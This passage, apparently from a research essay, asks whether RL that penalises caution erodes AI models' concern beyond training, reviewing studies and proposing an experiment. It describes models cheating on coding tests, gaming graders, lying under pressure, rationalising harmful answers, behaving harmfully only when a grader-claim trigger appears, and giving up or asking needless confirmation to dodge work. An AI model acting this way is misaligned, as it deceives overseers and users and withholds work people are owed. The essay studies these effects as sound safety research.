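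Giving this reward for every report would teach models to give up. On any task with less than a 50 percent chance of success, reporting an obstacle would bring a higher average reward than trying. OpenAI already tests for a version of this problem, in which an agent avoids work by asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the obstacle is real, which the developer knows if they put it there.

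Let $q$ be the probability the model assigns to the obstacle being real, meaning that only a forbidden shortcut would complete the task. Suppose the model passes 70 percent of tasks that have no real obstacle, and a state check fails any rollout that takes the shortcut. The expected reward is $0.5q$ for reporting and $0.7(1-q)$ for continuing, so reporting has the higher expected reward when $q$ is above about 0.58. In the virtual machine example, a thorough search for the three names could raise $q$ well above that.

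If the grader can't detect the shortcut, continuing may earn 0.7 whether or not the obstacle is real. Deleting three other machines frees as much space as deleting the right ones, so a test that measures only free space would pass. Reporting the obstacle for a reward of 0.5 would then never be the better choice. To prevent this, the developer also has to check that the other machines are still running.

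## Whether caution lost in training is lost elsewhere

A model whose training never rewards stopping, asking or looking first could learn to skip these steps only when working in that scaffold with those tools. Or it could become less cautious in general, including when a person asks about their medication.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model has stopped asking questions in its training containers. In an ordinary chat, a user then tells it to move their mother's appointment to Friday, and the calendar shows two. If the habit carries over to chat, the model is more likely than before training to pick one and move it; otherwise, it asks which one they mean as often as it used to.

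The two hypotheses are harder to tell apart on a developer's own machine. A deployed coding agent may use the same scaffold and commands as in training, so a local habit can persist there, depending on which cue triggers it. If the cue is a disposable container, the model should go back to looking inside folders once the files belong to someone, but it won't if the cue is merely a command line.

Conversations are therefore the better test of a general loss, but good results there do little to reassure people who use coding agents.

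The mathematics training that Song and colleagues studied also reduced abstention on factual questions. Those questions came with the same instructions, so the loss of caution spread to another subject but not to another format.

### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

The main evidence against a general loss of caution comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* by Cho, Song and colleagues (2025). They compared six models trained with verifiable rewards, five on mathematics and one on code, with the models they started from. All came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. For contrast, they also tested two 32-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples.

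Each model received 1,418 prompts from five test sets, which cover hate speech, physical safety and other harmful or contentious subjects. One grading model rated how harmful each answer was from 0 to 4, and another judged whether it was harmful. After training with verifiable rewards, the share of harmful answers was 3.2 percentage points lower on average, and the ratings hardly changed. Imitation raised the share by about 25 points.

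The average covers very different models. The table combines the paper's five test sets, weighted by their number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
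| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole improvement comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little caution before training. In the other four runs, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rate on the largest test set rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, which chance would not easily explain.

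Verifiable rewards did far less damage to refusals than imitation, but still reduced them somewhat in the models that had refused most often. The experiment also measured a behaviour that training never penalised, because mathematics problems don't ask for hate speech. The tests did not cover asking questions, checking work or protecting files.

### The argument from independence

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why safety should survive. They treat each answer as following one of many possible paths. Path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of succeeding at the task and $s(r)$ of being safe. Training maximises success minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities $p_0$ (a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures the distance). The best the model can do is then

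$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_0(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each path becomes more or less likely according to its success alone. The resulting change in the safety rate is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,\,w)}{\text{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change. This is a precise version of the reassuring claim that a trait survives when reward doesn't depend on it.

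The same formula gives a very different answer when caution lowers reward. If eight rollouts on the leap-year bug all pass, but half lose 0.02 reward for a careful check, we can use reward in place of success in the formula. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a careful rollout by $e^{-0.02/\beta}$. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, which makes this factor $e^{-20}$. Careful rollouts would fall from half of the total to about two in a billion. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, about 27 percent would still be careful.

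Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. But their assumption of independence fails as soon as caution reduces reward. Their second result allows for such failures by limiting the change in safety according to how far the model's probabilities have moved. In the leap-year example, this limit is 1, or 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any change in safety.

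Not every developer uses the KL penalty, either. The recipe in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) omits it and penalizes overlong responses, though it also rewards safe answers directly.

A more serious gap in the argument is that the proof finds the best behaviour for each prompt separately, as if training on a bug report could not affect an answer about medication. In a real network, the same weights produce both responses. The two hypotheses disagree about whether training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on another, and only experiments can settle that question.

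Two studies suggest that harmless training can weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, models complied more with harmful requests, often after concluding in their reasoning that a request was less harmful than it looked. A small amount of safety reasoning data largely reversed this. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking records of agents performing tasks also weakened refusals, in several models and domains, and that adding a suitable opening to the model's response restored them. Such easy recovery suggests that the models could still recognise harm. Neither result shows what happens when training penalises caution.

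### Training a model to break its own rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a written constitution of five rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America, such as mild cheddar, to six European ones. The last two rules work as tracers because the original model rarely shows these preferences and a choice between two options reveals them.

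The training had three stages: documents about the rules, example answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked each answer against the constitution. Afterwards the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. Khursheed, Morris and Roger made three versions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and found that the reasons made little difference to the results.

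In one experiment, researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests reworded as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model answered 82 percent of new requests of this kind harmfully, up from 8 percent. The models with a constitution had reached 60 percent by then, but they had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 percent for the model without a constitution.

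In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. They then tested the models on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent after training. The two constitution models reached 52 and 13 percent after the same training.

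Away from the rewarded behaviour, some of the teaching survived. School of Reward Hacks is a test made up mostly of short writing tasks that announce an easily gamed grading method, such as counting certain words in a thank-you note. Even after training that rewarded cheating at code, the constitution models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model did. On MASK, a test in which a model is under pressure to tell someone something it believes to be false, the training on harmful requests raised lying in the original model but barely in the others. (It did make every model take more harmful actions in staged workplace scenarios.)

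Khursheed and colleagues also tried to keep the models following the rules during the cheating experiment by devoting about a quarter of the training text to conversations in which the models earned reward for following the constitution. The models cheated at code as much as before, but they gamed 24 to 26 percent of tasks on School of Reward Hacks, compared with 37 percent when the added conversations were ordinary chat. Because the School of Reward Hacks tasks resemble conversation, these results fit the local-habit hypothesis well.

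A further experiment suggests how training can confine a habit to one context. Harmful answers earned reward only if the request opened with a paragraph claiming that the user was one of the model's graders. Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without this opening. By the end, it answered 96 percent of requests harmfully with the opening and under 1 percent without it. The behaviour spread first, and penalties for complying without the opening then confined it. Training only on unattended coding tasks includes no penalties for careless behaviour in conversations, so a similar spread could go uncorrected.

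### Bug fixing with nothing to oppose

Khursheed and colleagues also trained two of the constitution models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, as a control. They restored the tests before grading so that a model couldn't pass by editing them. After 50 training steps, both models cheated less on impossible repository tasks than before. Other measures moved in different directions.

| Measure | Rules backed by the constitution's authority | Rules backed by American interests |
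|---|---|---|
| Lying on MASK | 18.6% → 25.2% | 18.2% → 22.7% |
| Harmful actions in workplace scenarios | 9.6% → 7.0% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Choosing the American company | almost always → 59.5% | almost always → 77.0% |

The rise in lying is surprising because fixing bugs doesn't obviously reward dishonesty towards people. In the second model, lying rose more after bug fixing than after training on hackable tasks, which raised it to 20.0 percent. But each figure after bug fixing comes from a single training run, so the order may be due to chance. Lying fell during the first two stages of teaching the constitution but had returned close to its original rate before bug fixing began, so the later rise wasn't simply a loss of the honesty that the constitution had taught.

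The results for the two tracers are a clearer warning. Nothing in the bug-fixing tasks opposed either preference, yet the preference for American companies weakened considerably while the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. The same happened in another control, which did not reward harmful answers. The models still chose the listed cheese 90.0 to 99.7 percent of the time, but the American company only 18.8 to 89.0 percent of the time. Some of the lowest figures came from runs that still rewarded answers for following the constitution.

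A preference can therefore fade even though no reward opposes it. One guess is that choosing a company by nationality conflicts with the even-handed advice the original model tended to give, while little else in the model depends on cheese. Even the cheese preference fell to 46.4 percent in one run of the cheating experiment. Leaving caution reward-neutral removes one cause of its loss but doesn't guarantee that it stays.

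Khursheed and colleagues warn that they studied one model family at one size, and taught each constitution only once. They also trained only a small set of added weights. The bug-fixing control had a single run per model and didn't vary length penalties, timeouts or answers to questions. It can't show whether the extra lying came from some penalty on honesty or from further training of any kind.

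### Alignment training followed by capability training

Earlier evidence is mixed. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims by secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the effects of this training weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities. They also cite Baines and colleagues (2026), who found that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data could erase the effects of teaching alignment through documents.

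OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026), tests that kind of teaching on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on worked examples and with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

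The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on tests further from them. The first two copies scored about the same on most chat tests, and none of the three differed significantly on average when tested as agents. The teaching had a narrow effect to begin with, so these results are weak evidence about whether a trait firmly established in a model would survive.

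As reinforcement learning went on, scores rose on every chat test except one about blackmail. One of the tests with rising scores measures concern for people's long-term well-being and freedom to choose, in areas such as health, education and law. If training on mathematics and code steadily removed this concern, scores on that test should have fallen. The models may have scored higher only because they reasoned better and met more of the grading criteria, and Korbak and colleagues don't rule this out. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rapid and general loss of concern.

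In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads. They replaced 5 percent of OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model is rewarded for traits such as honesty and planning for the worst case. In one, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change, and at most updates a few robots on their chargers, with a way to undo the update.

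The resulting model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests, and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The comparison model had trained on the usual data with the same computing power. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks was 0.400, against 0.136 for the comparison model. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same multi-subject conversations produced no significant gains, so the improvement depended more on what was rewarded than on which subjects the conversations covered.

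Some of the gain came from the model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model had refused.

They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had skipped the reinforcement learning stage. Given that comparison, the greater resistance could come from large amounts of reinforcement learning of any kind. The fine-tuning also taught harmful behaviour, so it is a different test from capability training that doesn't target that behaviour.

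The health result seems to contradict Khursheed and colleagues, who found that conversations about the constitution didn't reduce cheating at code. The models differ, but so do the rewards. Khursheed and colleagues used coding tasks that a model could always pass by cheating, while OpenAI's usual data may have rewarded cheating much less often. A trait could then spread from conversations into code as long as the coding rewards don't work against it. If so, lost caution may spread too, and a container that penalises checking could undo what a model learned about checking elsewhere.

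### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to isolate how a length penalty, a timeout rule or an unanswered question affects a model's concern for others. The closest experiments, by Balaji and colleagues and in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, combine a length penalty with a reward for safety. The safety reward may restore whatever caution the penalty removes, so these experiments can't show the effect of the penalty alone.

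A direct test would train copies of one model on the same bug-fixing tasks, with the same tests and number of updates, and change one rule at a time.

| Version | Extra text | Timeouts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | no charge | masked | answered |
| Length charge | 0.00002 per token | masked | answered |
| Timeout penalty | no charge | scored 0 | answered |
| Silence | no charge | masked | automatic reply |

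Masked timeouts would also have to be left out of the group average, or the version without a length penalty would still slightly favour quick rollouts. A fifth version could apply a penalty of similar size to something unrelated to caution, such as blank lines in the patch. If this changed the model as much as the length penalty did, the damage would come from adding a penalty of any kind.

The researchers would count the model's questions and checks in the training scaffold before and after training. They would repeat the count on copies of a developer's machine, where the files clearly belong to someone, and in conversations about other people's interests. In the conversations, a model trained to be brief may seem less considerate merely because it writes less. One remedy is to have the model choose between two actions that take equally few words, such as cancelling a shared booking now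 or asking the other guest first.

If the loss is confined to the scaffold, the versions should differ there but give similar answers in conversation. If it is general, the penalised versions should also be less considerate in conversation. The version that isn't penalised for caution would test Byrnes's claim that the amount of reward-driven learning causes the loss. If he is right, that version should lose nearly as much concern as the others.

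If scores vary by about 3 points between repeated runs of the same version, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between versions takes around seven runs of each. It would also help to teach each copy an unrelated preference beforehand, such as one about cheese, because a version that loses this preference as fast as it loses concern may simply be forgetting.
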